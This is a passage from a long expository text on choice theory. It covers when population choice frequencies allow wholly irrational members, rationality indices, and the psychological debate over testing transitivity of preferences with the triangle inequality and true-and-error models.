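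The bounds also apply to the logit model, which economists widely use to describe choice frequencies. Each option has a positive weight, and its share of a menu is its weight divided by the total weight of the options on that menu. These frequencies always pass the population test. The only correlation bound to check is the one for the ranking from heaviest to lightest, since this ranking picks the most popular option on every menu. Caliari and Petri show that an irrational representation exists whenever the largest weight is no more than K − 2 times the smallest. With three options, the ratio can be up to 2, and with four, up to 9. This condition is stricter than necessary. If one of four options has a weight of 9 and the others have a weight of 1, the sum in the correlation bound is only about 7.2, well below the limit of 9.

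### What "sufficiently uncorrelated" means

Caliari and Petri summarise their theorem by saying that a rational population has an irrational representation if and only if its preferences are sufficiently uncorrelated. "Correlation" here is a count of shared choices. Let n(P, P′) be the number of menus in P's sum on which the rankings P and P′ lead to the same choice, and let μ(P′) be the share of people who hold P′. Then, for a rational population,

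Σ ρ(c_P(A), A) = Σ μ(P′) n(P, P′),

where the second sum runs over all rankings P′. The right-hand side is the number of menus on which the average person agrees with P. Caliari and Petri compare this to Kendall's rank correlation, a standard statistic that counts how often two orderings agree and disagree.

Suppose some of the restaurant's diners rank chicken first, steak second and frogs' legs third, and all the others share a different ranking. Agreement between the two rankings affects which splits between the groups have an irrational representation. The table lists these splits.

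| Second ranking | Menus on which the two rankings differ | Share holding the first ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken, frogs' legs, steak | 1 of 4 | None possible |
| Steak, chicken, frogs' legs | 2 of 4 | Exactly 50% |
| Frogs' legs, chicken, steak | 3 of 4 | 33.3% to 50% |
| Steak, frogs' legs, chicken | 3 of 4 | 50% to 66.7% |
| Frogs' legs, steak, chicken | 4 of 4 | 33.3% to 66.7% |

The range widens as the two groups disagree more. If they differ only about their two worst dishes, everyone orders chicken whenever it is available, and nobody can be irrational.

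The requirement is weaker than "sufficiently uncorrelated" suggests, because people need not have independent or opposed tastes. With four options, the average person can agree with a ranking on nine of the ten menus in its sum. Suppose the restaurant adds lobster, which every diner likes best, while half still prefer chicken to steak, half prefer steak to chicken, and all rank frogs' legs last. The two groups make the same choice from nine of the 11 menus and differ only when the menu has both chicken and steak but no lobster. The frequencies still have an irrational representation, in which half the diners switch from steak to chicken when frogs' legs are added to a menu of chicken and steak, and the other half switch from chicken to steak.

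### Why violations do not cancel with two budgets

In the restaurant, irrational diners can offset one another. If a diner who switches to steak and one who switches to chicken exchanged their choices from the chicken-and-steak menu, both would become rational and the frequencies would stay the same. With two budgets, exchanging choices would leave two violators irrational, because both bought an inner bundle on each budget.

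The two-budget case also lacks the building blocks of the proof. In the restaurant, a diner who departs from a ranking on a single menu becomes irrational, unless that menu contains only her two lowest-ranked dishes. With two budgets, a bargain hunter who changes one purchase becomes an apple lover or a pear lover, both of whom are rational. An apple lover who changes her second purchase and a pear lover who changes her first both become violators, but of the same type.

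Caliari and Petri extend the theorem to some collections that do not include every possible menu. They call these collections rich, and in them single departures are irrational in the way the proof requires. With four or more options, it is enough to observe all the menus of three, or the full menu together with every menu that leaves out one option. The sum then omits the menu of a ranking's worst three options in the first case, and the menu of all its options except the best in the second, instead of the menu of its worst two.

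Other collections are not rich. Suppose people choose only from {a, d}, {b, c} and {a, b, c, d}. Someone who ranks the options a, b, c, d chooses a from the first menu, b from the second and a from the third. If she chose c instead of b from the second menu, the ranking a, c, b, d would fit. If she chose b instead of a from the third, the ranking b, a, c, d would fit. Her choices are irrational only if she makes both changes, because she then chooses c over b in the pair but chooses b from the third menu, where c is available.

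Household surveys can present the same difficulty. When someone chooses from only some of the possible menus, their choices may be inconsistent with every ranking only because they form a long cycle, and creating such a cycle typically takes more than one departure from a ranking. The theorem therefore does not settle whether a population with no rational member could have produced the British spending data.

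## How many irrational members a passing population can contain

When diners split 51/49 between chicken and steak, as many as 98% of them may be irrational. Caliari and Petri give a formula for the largest irrational share that any given set of choice frequencies allows.

### The largest possible share

For each ranking P, take the sum in its correlation bound and subtract the limit, K − 2. If the result is positive, it is the excess for P. Then

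largest irrational share = 1 − (the largest excess for any ranking),

or 100% if there is no excess. At 51/49 the excess is 2%, which gives the figure of 98%. At 70/30, chicken's three shares add up to 70 + 70 + 100 = 240%, so the excess is 40% and the largest irrational share is 60%. In the population that reaches it, 40% of diners rank chicken, steak, frogs' legs, 30% switch to steak when frogs' legs are available, and 30% switch to chicken.

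We can also calculate the largest irrational share by counting departures from each ranking P. Let D(P) be the total, over the K − 1 menus in P's sum, of the shares of people who do not choose P's favourite. The excess for P is 1 − D(P), so the largest irrational share is the lowest D(P) of any ranking, or 100% if that is smaller. At 70/30, 30% of diners reject chicken on the full menu and 30% reject it on the menu of chicken and steak, for a total of 60%. Every irrational person must depart from P on at least one of P's K − 1 menus, so the irrational share cannot exceed D(P).

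Caliari and Petri show that a population can reach the limit. Only one ranking and its twin can have an excess, and they set aside just enough people with those rankings to remove it. The rest then satisfy the correlation bounds, so irrational people can replace them all. Choice frequencies therefore never prove that a population contains rational people with two substantially different rankings.

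Any smaller irrational share is also possible, because we can mix this population with the wholly rational one. The last column of the table shows an intermediate case, in which a diner's choice from one menu is independent of her choice from another.

| Split between chicken and steak | Largest irrational share | Irrational share if choices are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 100% | 50% |
| 51/49 | 98% | 50% |
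| 70/30 | 60% | 42% |
| 90/10 | 20% | 18% |
| 100/0 | 0% | 0% |

Caliari and Petri think the true share of rational people is probably higher than the minimum their formula gives. If tastes persist from one menu to the next, the irrational share will also be lower than the figures in the last column.

### Why almost every population leaves room for some

A passing population can contain irrational people unless D(P) is zero for some ranking P, which means that everyone chooses P's top-ranked option from every menu except the pair of P's two lowest-ranked options, where their choices may differ. In a logit model, some share of people choose each option on every menu, so the population can always contain some irrational members.

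Counting departures also explains why every member of a logit population can be irrational when no option's weight is more than K − 2 times another's. On any menu, at least 1/(K − 1) of the population then does not choose the option with the largest weight. Over K − 1 menus, these shares add up to at least 100%.

The weights can also differ much more. With four options, one can be a million times as heavy as each of the other three if those three have equal weights. Disagreement about the three lighter options alone brings D(P) to 2/3 + 1/2 + 1/2, or 167%.

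A population may contain many irrational people even when each option has a much larger weight than the next. For example, if each option has ten times the weight of the next, 91% of people choose the heavier of two neighbouring options.

| Number of options | Largest irrational share |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 5 | 100% |

The share rises because each extra option adds menus, and a small minority on each new menu adds to the total number of departures.

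### How many can behave in any way at all

These maximum shares assume that the irrational people's mistakes combine in a way that lets the population pass the test. Caliari and Petri proved that if every ranking has some followers among the rational members, the population will still pass with up to a certain share of irrational people, however they behave. Above that share, some patterns of irrational behaviour will make it fail.

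Suppose a share *r* of the diners are rational and divide equally among the six rankings of chicken, steak and frogs' legs. A third of them choose chicken from the full menu, and half choose it over steak. The other diners all make the same mistake, choosing chicken from the full menu but steak when only chicken and steak are on offer. Chicken's share is then *r*/3 + (1 − *r*) on the full menu and *r*/2 on the smaller one. Regularity, which with three options is all the population test requires, demands that

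*r*/2 ≥ *r*/3 + 1 − *r*,

so *r* must be at least 6/7. No other behaviour could do more damage. Among the rational diners, each dish loses *r*/6 when a third dish joins a pair, and irrational diners can raise its share by at most 1 − *r*.

As with the two budgets, rational people's choices mask the violations. One-sixth of the rational diners rank frogs' legs first and chicken second, so they choose chicken from the pair but not when frogs' legs are also available. Each of them offsets one irrational diner, who chooses chicken only when frogs' legs are available. When the population contains as many irrational diners as it can and still pass, each group makes up one-seventh of it.

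With three options, equal division among the rankings is the most favourable case, because the smallest group of rational people sets the limit. If that group makes up a share *s* of the rational members, *r* must be at least 1/(1 + *s*). In the population of tea, coffee and juice drinkers, the smallest group was 10%, so the population would still pass if people with arbitrary behaviour were added, up to 9% of the new total. In the original restaurant, nobody ranked frogs' legs first, and even a few one-way switchers would make the population fail.

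With four options and equally common rankings, at least 24/25 of the population must be rational for it to pass whatever its irrational members do. That limits the irrational share to 4%, compared with 14% for three options. Adding options tends to raise the number of irrational people a passing population could contain, but in this case it lowers the number it can contain and still be certain to pass.

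The limit is less strict if mistakes partly cancel. Suppose a share *t* of diners switch to steak when frogs' legs are available, and half as many, *t*/2, switch to chicken. The remaining 1 − 3*t*/2 are rational, with all rankings equally common. When frogs' legs are added to the menu, steak gains a net *t*/2 from the switchers and loses (1 − 3*t*/2)/6 from the rational diners. The population passes as long as the gain is no larger than the loss, so *t* can be at most 2/9. The two kinds of switcher can then make up to 2/9 + 1/9 = 1/3 of the population.

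In general, the population passes if switchers make up at most 1/(1 + 6*d*) of it, where *d* is the difference in number between the two kinds of switchers, divided by the total number of switchers.

| How the switchers divide | Largest share that always passes |
|---|---|
| All one way | 14% |
| 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 60 to 40 | 45% |
| 55 to 45 | 63% |
| Equally | 100% |

Caliari and Petri expect irrational behaviour in real data to be less extreme than the worst case, and conclude that passing populations with irrational members are probably common. How far this holds depends on what causes the mistakes. Careless slips may well go in both directions, but a decoy that makes one product look better pushes most people the same way. In that case the one-way figure is a better guide, and a population with many people swayed this way is likely to fail.

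### Small changes in the frequencies

Even when a population has no irrational representation, another with very similar choice frequencies does. Caliari and Petri proved that with N options, changing each frequency by no more than

1 / (2ᴺ − N − 2)

is enough to turn any passing population into one that has an irrational representation. The denominator is K − 1, the number of menus in each correlation bound.

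| Number of options | Largest change needed in any frequency |
|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3 percentage points |
| 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

With five options, the proof replaces one in every 25 followers of each ranking with someone who has the reverse ranking. This changes no frequency by more than 1/25. Each resulting mixture of a ranking and its reverse meets the correlation bound exactly, so irrational types can replace it as before.

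A unanimous population cannot contain any irrational members, but a population whose choice frequencies differ from the unanimous one's by at most four percentage points could consist entirely of them. The largest possible irrational share is therefore hard to estimate from a sample. With five options, it depends on a total over 25 menus, so an error of one point in the same direction on each menu can change the estimate by 25 points.

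The limit result depends heavily on how strictly rationality is defined. Suppose someone has a ranking but fails to choose her favourite 2% of the time, independently on each menu. One slip on any menu in her ranking's sum makes her irrational. With three options, the sum has three menus, and she gets through them all without a slip 94% of the time. With five options, it has 25 menus, and the figure falls to 60%. With ten, it has 1,012, and she almost never avoids a slip, even though her error rate on each menu is the same.

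### How far these people are from rational

Most people would not call someone irrational for one odd choice out of 26. Economists have several measures of how far a person's choices are from fitting a ranking. One of them, the Houtman-Maks index, is based on the fewest observations one must remove to make the rest consistent. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) describes this as finding the minimum number of outliers. Each person in Caliari and Petri's construction has one outlier.

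With three options, this index does not separate mild from serious cases, because each of the 18 irrational choice functions can be made to fit a ranking by changing the choice on one menu. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester propose the swaps index, which also takes account of how bad each choice is. For a given ranking, they count the options on each menu that rank above the chosen one, weight each count by how often the choice occurs, and add up the results. The index is the lowest total that any ranking gives. Of the 18 irrational choice functions, 12 need one swap and six need two. In those six, the option chosen from the full menu is rejected when paired with either of the others.

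The differences are larger with more options. Suppose a diner ranks lobster, chicken, steak, soup and frogs' legs in that order, and follows this ranking on all but one of the 26 menus. The table compares three possible exceptions. The swaps are unweighted, and the last column counts the other menus where her choice directly contradicts the exception.

| Her one exception | Menus to remove | Swaps | Contradicting menus |
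|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken from all five dishes | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Frogs' legs from all five dishes | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Frogs' legs instead of lobster, with nothing else on offer | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Counting contradictions can give odd results when a person faces some menus more often than others. Apesteguia and Ballester show this with three options. Suppose 70% of a diner's usual choices are between chicken and steak, and each of the other three menus accounts for 10%. She follows the ranking chicken, steak, frogs' legs except once, when choosing from the full menu. If she takes steak that time, she contradicts 80% of her usual choices, but if she takes frogs' legs, she contradicts only 30%, so by this count choosing her second-best dish is more irrational than choosing her worst.

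The swaps index avoids this problem but has others. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) gives examples in which a person's two systems of thinking favour different options, and the swaps index rates her as less rational even though she makes the rational choice more often. Carpentiere, Giarlotta and Watson, in *A rational measure of irrationality*, instead define a distance between choice functions and measure how far a person's choice function is from the nearest rational one. Petralia, in *A measure of choice irrationality based on opposite judgements*, considers people who compromise between a ranking and its opposite by moving their top few options to the bottom in reverse order. The more options they move, the more irrational they count as.

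Economists can measure inconsistency in purchases in terms of money. One common score, the critical cost efficiency index, equals 1 if a shopper is consistent. A score of 0.95 means that some utility function ranks each purchase above every bundle that was more than 5% cheaper (*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, 2025). In *The money pump as a measure of revealed preference violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum calculate how much money a trader could extract from a shopper by exploiting her inconsistencies. They found many inconsistencies in households' food purchases, but most involved little money.

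The count of departures also limits how many people can be far from rational. Someone at least two menus away from every ranking accounts for at least two departures, so the share of such people in the population is at most D(P)/2. For people at least three menus away, the limit is D(P)/3. In the earlier example with four dishes, where 90% of diners share one ranking and 10% have its reverse, D(P) is 100%, so at most half of the diners could be two or more menus away from every ranking.

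The limit is looser where tastes are more varied. If all 24 rankings of four dishes are equally common, each dish gets an equal share of every menu it is on. Diners who order at random, like Becker's impulsive households, would produce the same frequencies. Only one in 864 such diners would be rational, and fewer than 2% would follow a ranking on every menu with at most one exception. So the frequencies do not always rule out people with no settled tastes.

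### Mistakes that follow one order

Assuming that people differ in only one respect, such as self-control or concern for the environment, narrows the possibilities. Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu (2021), in *Progressive Random Choice*, begin with an order of the options, such as from least to most tempting. They call a population progressive if its members can be lined up so that, on every menu, each person's choice is at least as high in the order as the choice of anyone behind her. For example, if someone with little self-control resists a dessert, those with more self-control resist it too. The members need not be rational.

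Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu proved that, for a given order, exactly one progressive population fits any choice frequencies. We find it by lining people up on each menu by how high their choices stand in the order, and assuming that everyone keeps the same place in line on every menu. With two goods, the same assumption gave the lowest share of violators.

Suppose we order the drinks from most to least caffeine, as coffee, tea and juice. The frequencies that passed the population test at the start then come from the following line of people.

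| Place in line | All three | Tea or coffee | Tea or juice | Coffee or juice | Rational? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 30% | Coffee | Coffee | Tea | Coffee | Yes |
| Next 10% | Tea | Coffee | Tea | Coffee | No |
| Next 20% | Tea | Tea | Tea | Coffee | Yes |
| Next 10% | Tea | Tea | Tea | Juice | Yes |
| Next 10% | Tea | Tea | Juice | Juice | No |
| Last 20% | Juice | Tea | Juice | Juice | Yes |

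Without the assumption, the irrational share could be anything from 0% to 100%. With it, the share is exactly 20%.

In the half-and-half restaurant, the assumption rules out irrational diners. The diner who switches to steak and the one who switches to chicken cannot be ordered in one line, because each makes a higher choice than the other on one of the two menus. If every diner keeps the same place in line for both menus, half choose chicken from both and half choose steak from both, so all are rational.

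Caliari and Petri show that almost no passing population has a representation that is both progressive and wholly irrational. The simplest case is when every option gets some share of every menu, as in a logit model. The first person in line then always chooses the highest option available and the last always chooses the lowest, so both have a ranking. To rule out wholly irrational representations, the restriction to one dimension has to apply to mistakes as well as to the tastes of rational people. The rankings in the half-and-half restaurant already differ in only one dimension, yet a crowd of switchers can replace them.

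We cannot tell from choice frequencies whether this restriction holds, because every set of frequencies fits exactly one progressive population for each order. The result can also depend on the order. If we put tea first, coffee second and juice last, 30% of the drinkers are irrational instead of 20%. An economist therefore needs some other reason to believe that people differ in only one way and to choose a particular order.

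Records of individual choices can be used to check whether people's patterns of choice form a progressive line. Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu looked at an experiment by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti in which people chose between schedules of payments over time, and found that the common patterns formed such a line. Diners who draw opposite conclusions from seeing frogs' legs on a menu would not form one.

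## Choices between gambles: the dispute over testing transitivity

Psychologists faced the same problem when they tested whether preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. They usually offer options in pairs, and often ask one person the same questions many times. The "population" may then be a single person's responses, and the choice frequencies are the share of times she chose each option.

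Suppose someone chooses between the gambles in each pair from a, b and c, over many rounds. In half the rounds she chooses a over b, b over c and c over a. In the other half she makes the opposite choice from every pair. Her choices never fit a ranking within a round, yet across all rounds she chooses each gamble in a pair half the time. The same shares would come from a second person who follows the ranking a, b, c in half the rounds and c, b, a in the other half, so a transitivity test that uses only these shares must pass both people.

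### The triangle inequality

With three options, some mixture of rankings can produce the pairwise shares if and only if

0 ≤ P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1.

Psychologists call this the triangle inequality. It is necessary because anyone with a ranking makes either one or two of the three choices in the cycle (a over b, b over c, c over a). In a mixture of rankings, the shares of the three choices therefore add up to between 1 and 2. Replacing P(c over a) with 1 − P(a over c) gives the inequality. For four or five options, it is enough that every set of three satisfies the inequality, but with six or more, further conditions apply.

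The same count shows how much cycling can go undetected. Someone who follows the cycle makes all three choices, and someone who follows the reverse cycle makes none. If every response pattern is cyclical and a share *f* of them go in the first direction, the three shares add up to 3*f*. The data pass the test whenever *f* is between one-third and two-thirds, so the two cycles don't have to balance exactly, unlike the two kinds of switcher in the half-and-half restaurant.

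More generally, with the three shares taken in order round the cycle, the first cycle can't be more common than the smallest share, and the reverse cycle can't be more common than 100% minus the largest. Both can reach these limits together, so cyclical patterns can make up at most 100% minus the gap between the largest and smallest shares. If someone takes a over b, b over c and a over c 95% of the time each, she takes c over a 5% of the time. The shares round the cycle are then 95%, 95% and 5%, so at most 10% of her patterns are cyclical. The limit is therefore tight for people who nearly always give the same answers, and much looser for people who waver.

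### Tversky's gambles and a new test

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky published an experiment with five gambles, in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. The chance of winning differed only slightly between neighbouring gambles. Tversky suspected that some people ignore such small differences and take the larger prize, but go by the chance of winning when the difference is large. They would then prefer each gamble to the one with the next smaller prize, but prefer the gamble with the smallest prize to the one with the largest. He offered every pair 20 times to eight students, selected from 18 volunteers as likely to behave this way, and reported cycles in their majority choices.

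Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), objected that a majority cycle is the wrong thing to look for. They describe a supervisor who always meets her student at whichever of three places is nearest. Because she teaches in a different building each day, her choices form a majority cycle like that of Condorcet's voters, although she follows a ranking every time. Someone can also avoid majority cycles and still fail the triangle inequality. If a person chooses a over b 90% of the time and b over c 90% of the time, any mixture of rankings would have them choose a over c at least 80% of the time, so a share of 70% would rule out every such mixture.

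When they applied the triangle inequality to Tversky's data, six of the eight students broke it at least slightly, but only one by more than chance would explain. They then ran their own experiment with 18 undergraduates, whom they did not select in advance. The experiment used three sets of five gambles: Tversky's, with the prizes updated to 2007 dollars; a set with equal average winnings; and a set whose prizes were gift certificates for things like coffee or films. Each person saw each of the ten pairs in a set 20 times and chose one gamble each time, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember.

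Of the 54 sets of data, 52 were consistent with a mixture of rankings at the 5% level. The two exceptions came from the same person, so 17 of the 18 participants passed with all three sets of gambles. Two or three false alarms in 54 tests would be unremarkable, but chance is a less convincing explanation when both failures come from one person. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 sets of data that pooled different people's choices, and found only four significant violations.

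To measure the power of their test, they picked 1,000 sets of shares at random from those that no mixture of rankings could produce, and simulated choices from each. The test rejected 76.6% of them. It therefore has good power against shares that break the inequality, but the person who alternates between opposite cycles has shares that satisfy it. The test would reject her no more often than it rejects people with rankings, however many choices she makes.

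Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledged that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but argued from parsimony that the simplest adequate model should stand until someone finds a better one. This argument has some force because, with five gambles, the transitive model requires the shares to satisfy 20 separate inequalities, whereas a model that allows every pattern of choice would fit any shares. But parsimony is a reason to prefer one explanation, and can't be used to estimate how often people's preferences form cycles.

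### Whole patterns instead of shares

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum agreed that majority cycles prove little, but thought the same criticism applied to the triangle inequality. His *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011) compares two imaginary people. One follows three rankings in 33, 33 and 34 of 100 rounds. The other follows one cycle in 66 rounds and the reverse cycle in 34. Their pairwise shares differ by no more than one percentage point, and both satisfy the triangle inequality. He concluded that researchers should record the combination of choices each person makes in each round.

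In another of his invented examples, a person chooses a over b in 79.5% of 200 rounds, b over c in 60% and c over a in 59.5%. These shares add up to 199%, just under the limit of 200%. The table shows her complete patterns and the predictions of two models.

| a or b | b or c | a or c | Fits a ranking? | Rounds | Prediction if choices are independent | Prediction of true-and-error model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
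| a | b | a | Yes | 25 | 39 | 25 |
| a | b | c | No | 71 | 55 | 71 |
| a | c | a | Yes | 39 | 27 | 40 |
| a | c | c | Yes | 24 | 38 | 24 |
| b | b | a | Yes | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| b | b | c | Yes | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| b | c | a | No | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| b | c | c | Yes | 6 | 10 | 6 |

The first model underlies the statistical test that Regenwetter and colleagues used. It assumes that the person draws a new ranking for every question, so her answer to one question has no bearing on her answer to the next. It fits these patterns badly. The second, a true-and-error model, assumes that her preferences, transitive or not, stay fixed throughout a round and that she sometimes makes mistakes in expressing them. It fits almost perfectly if her true preferences follow the first cycle in 66% of rounds and the ranking a, c, b in the other 34%, with mistakes in about a fifth of her answers. No version of this model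 that allowed only rankings fitted nearly as well.

Researchers can estimate the error rate by asking each question twice in the same round. If a person errs with probability *e*, independently each time, her two answers will differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If the two answers differ for 18% of questions, *e* is 10%, so 10% of answers can be expected to contradict true preferences.

Errors can also make a person with transitive preferences fail the triangle inequality. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) give the example of someone who always ranks x above y and y above z, but errs 5% of the time when choosing between x and y or between y and z, and 25% of the time when choosing between x and z. The shares of her choices that match her ranking give 95 + 95 − 75 = 115%, above the limit of 100%. When people make mistakes, the inequality can't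 settle whether their preferences are transitive, whether they pass or fail it.

Looking at patterns still requires assumptions. A person who always has a ranking, but changes it between questions, can give answers that form a cycle. If she chooses a over b, b over c and c over a two-thirds of the time each, independently, she will complete the cycle in about 30% of rounds (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). A cyclical pattern reveals cyclical preferences only if her preferences stayed the same while she answered.

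### Are repeated choices independent?

The dispute therefore turned to whether people's answers are independent. Birnbaum reanalysed an earlier experiment of his in which 327 people chose twice from each of ten pairs of gambles like Tversky's. For one pair, 181 people chose the safer gamble both times; if their answers had been independent, about 143 would have been expected to. The data contradicted independence for all ten pairs, while a true-and-error model with the same number of parameters fitted all ten. But differences in taste between people would produce the same pattern, since someone who likes safe gambles will tend to choose them twice, so the result does not show that any one person's answers depend on one another.

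He also found evidence of drift within individuals. In the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, 15 of the 18 participants gave more similar answers in rounds that were close together than in rounds that were far apart. If answers had not drifted, the probability of at least 15 participants doing so would have been 0.004.

In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) responded on behalf of Regenwetter's group. They counted how often each participant's answer changed from one presentation of a pair of gambles to the next. A participant who chooses one gamble with a constant probability θ, independently each time, should change answers 38θ(1 − θ) times on average over 20 presentations. The actual number differed significantly from this in 17 of 540 tests, or about 3%, which is no more than chance would produce.

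This test examines one pair at a time, so it can't detect dependence between pairs. Suppose the person who alternates between opposite cycles instead tosses a coin before each round to decide which cycle to follow. Her answers to any one question are then a series of coin tosses, so she passes the test, even though her answer to one question in a round determines her answers to the other two.

In 2012 Birnbaum proposed two further tests of independence. Cha and colleagues objected that the tests' false-alarm rate was unknown and that no participant failed with all three sets of gambles. Their own figures weaken both objections. When they simulated independent choices, tests at the 5% level raised false alarms between 4.2% and 6.4% of the time, close to the intended rate. When they applied the two tests to all 54 sets of data, 29 of roughly 108 results were significant, whereas chance would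 produce about five. The tests may not identify which participants violated independence, but it is hard to believe that none did.

The triangle inequality still applies when a person's answers depend on one another. If her mixture of rankings drifts during an experiment, the average of all her mixtures is still a mixture of rankings, so her overall shares will satisfy the inequality. Only the statistical test, which decides whether a violation is too large to be chance, requires independent answers. Cha and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the first four presentations of each pair, in case participants had still been learning the task. The results hardly changed, although one more data set failed.

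Their stronger objection to true-and-error models was that these models let preferences change only between rounds, even though participants do not know where a round begins. In this experiment, participants sometimes saw one pair twice before they saw another at all. If preferences and errors could change at any moment, a true-and-error model would fit any data. Five gambles also allow 1,024 patterns of choice from the ten pairs, far too many to compare using 20 rounds. Birnbaum maintained in a further paper in 2013 that the models are testable. The example of 200 rounds shows that they are testable with three options and enough rounds, provided that preferences stay the same within a round.

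Among four of Tversky's five gambles, Participant 4 in the experiment took the larger prize 80%, 85% and 90% of the time when choosing between neighbouring gambles, but took the better chance of winning 80% of the time when choosing between the two furthest apart. By the Fréchet bound, at least 80 + 85 + 90 + 80 − 300 = 35% of the 20 rounds, or seven, must have contained the complete cycle that Tversky predicted, and 12 did. If Participant 4 had drawn a new ranking for every question, a result this extreme would have had a probability of at most 0.008, or about 0.04 after allowing for the five ways of choosing four gambles from five. Birnbaum was unsure whether the cycle was real. Participant 4's data passed the triangle test in the main analysis, but they were the set that failed when the first four presentations were removed.

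### How common are real cycles?

Both sides accept that a majority cycle does not prove that anyone's preferences are cyclical, and that Tversky's evidence was weak. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found that only one of his violations was statistically significant. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky decision making*, note that later experiments by both camps failed to reproduce the pattern he reported. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found many people with predictable majority cycles, but such cycles can also come from changing rankings. Birnbaum's objection rests on a settled mathematical point, that pairwise shares cannot distinguish a mixture of rankings from a suitable mixture of cycles.

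Researchers still dispute how many people have cyclical preferences. For one set of three gambles, Birnbaum estimated from the 327 participants that about 1% did. Among the 183 who changed at most one of their ten answers when asked again, 77% followed the same ranking and another 9% followed its exact reverse. For people this consistent, the choice of statistical model makes little difference.

David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna also reported predictable cycles in 2018, and Birnbaum reanalysed their data with a true-and-error model in 2020. Butler (2020) wrote in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* that the reanalysis generally supported the original finding. However, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe Birnbaum as arguing that changing preferences together with errors could explain the patterns.

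Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to resolve the question with response times. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, and make more mistakes when nearly indifferent. If cycles come from mistakes, at least one choice in each cycle should tend to be slow. They examined two earlier experiments with gambles, and counted a choice as fast if the person's average time for it was below their median.

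| Experiment | Possible cycles | Majority cycles per person | Cycles with only fast choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Stober and others, 2015 | 95 | 19.5 | 54% |
| Kalenscher and others, 2010 | 306 | 47.2 | 90% |

Under their stricter full method, they infer that someone prefers x to y only if, for every response time, she chose x within that time at least as often as y. They report that a substantial proportion of the cycles remain under this test, and that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain them.

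That conclusion depends on the link between speed and strength of preference. Suppose the supervisor who always picks the nearest meeting place takes the same time over every choice. She chooses each place over the next in the cycle two-thirds of the time, so the more frequent choice is ahead at every response time. The method would classify her preferences as cyclic, although she always follows a ranking. It excludes this case by assuming that choices are faster when the momentary difference in value is larger, and that this relationship is the same for every pair. That assumption is reasonable for many decisions, but it may not hold for people who apply a simple rule.

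The 2010 experiment has also been disputed because its researchers used their own index to classify 18 of 30 participants as intransitive. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, objected that the index did not come from any model of choice, and reclassified the participants by two established criteria.

The direction of the cycles also matters, because cycles in opposite directions can offset one another in pooled data. Tversky expected people to take the larger prize when the chances of winning were similar and the better chance when the chances differed widely. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues often found the opposite pattern, in which people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance, then gave up a much better chance for a much larger prize.

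### Allowing people to differ

In many models that allow for randomness in individual choice, a person chooses more consistently the further apart two options are in value. If she usually takes a over b and b over c, she should take a over c at least as often as she makes either of those choices. Data pooled from a group often break this rule, and some economists have inferred from this that certain options are hard to compare.

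Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, asks whether differences between people could explain the violations instead. In John Clithero's snack experiment, participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. A single person who followed the rule would have chosen KitKat over fruit snacks at least 84% of the time. A group in which each person has a fixed ranking can produce these shares exactly, if 58% rank KitKat first and fruit snacks last, 3% rank KitKat first and M&M's last, and the other 39% rank fruit snacks first.

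Si calls a set of shares collectively rationalizable by a model if it is a weighted average of the choice probabilities of individuals who each satisfy the model. To find all such shares, Si works out every set of choice probabilities one individual could have under the model, then takes all possible weighted averages of them. Like Kitamura and Stoye, Si then bases the test on the distance between the observed shares and the nearest of these averages.

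Differences between people and difficult comparisons can explain different patterns of choice. If a is chosen over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time, and a over c only 60% of the time, the choices could come from one person who finds a and c hard to compare, but not from any group of people who follow the rule. If the shares are instead two-thirds, two-thirds and one-third, they could come from such a group but not from such a person. For three options, a group of people who follow the rule can produce a set of shares exactly when the shares satisfy the triangle inequality. This is because everyone who follows the rule satisfies the inequality, averaging preserves it, and groups of people with fixed rankings can produce every set of shares it allows.

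Si applied the test to the snack choices and to an experiment in which people judged the similarity of images. In both, differences between people accounted for more of the observed data than difficult comparisons did. The model based on differences between people also ruled out more randomly generated data, so it did not fit better simply by being more permissive. This is good evidence against inferring from pooled shares alone that comparisons are difficult.

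Aggregate choices consistent with transitivity are weaker evidence that the individuals' preferences are transitive. In the snack example, 84% of participants chose KitKat over M&M's, 58% chose M&M's over fruit snacks, and 39% chose fruit snacks over KitKat. As many as 55% of participants could have cyclical preferences and still produce these shares. In that case, 39% would prefer KitKat to M&M's, M&M's to fruit snacks and fruit snacks to KitKat, 16% would have the reverse preferences, and the remaining 45% would all rank KitKat first.

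## Following the same person from choice to choice

Each participant in the snack experiment chose only once from each pair. As Si notes, one answer per pair is too little to estimate how often a person would choose KitKat over M&M's. But it is enough to check whether that person's answers about KitKat, M&M's and fruit snacks form a cycle, if the researcher keeps each person's answers together. Combining everyone's answers into shares for each pair loses this information.

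### From sales totals to individual records

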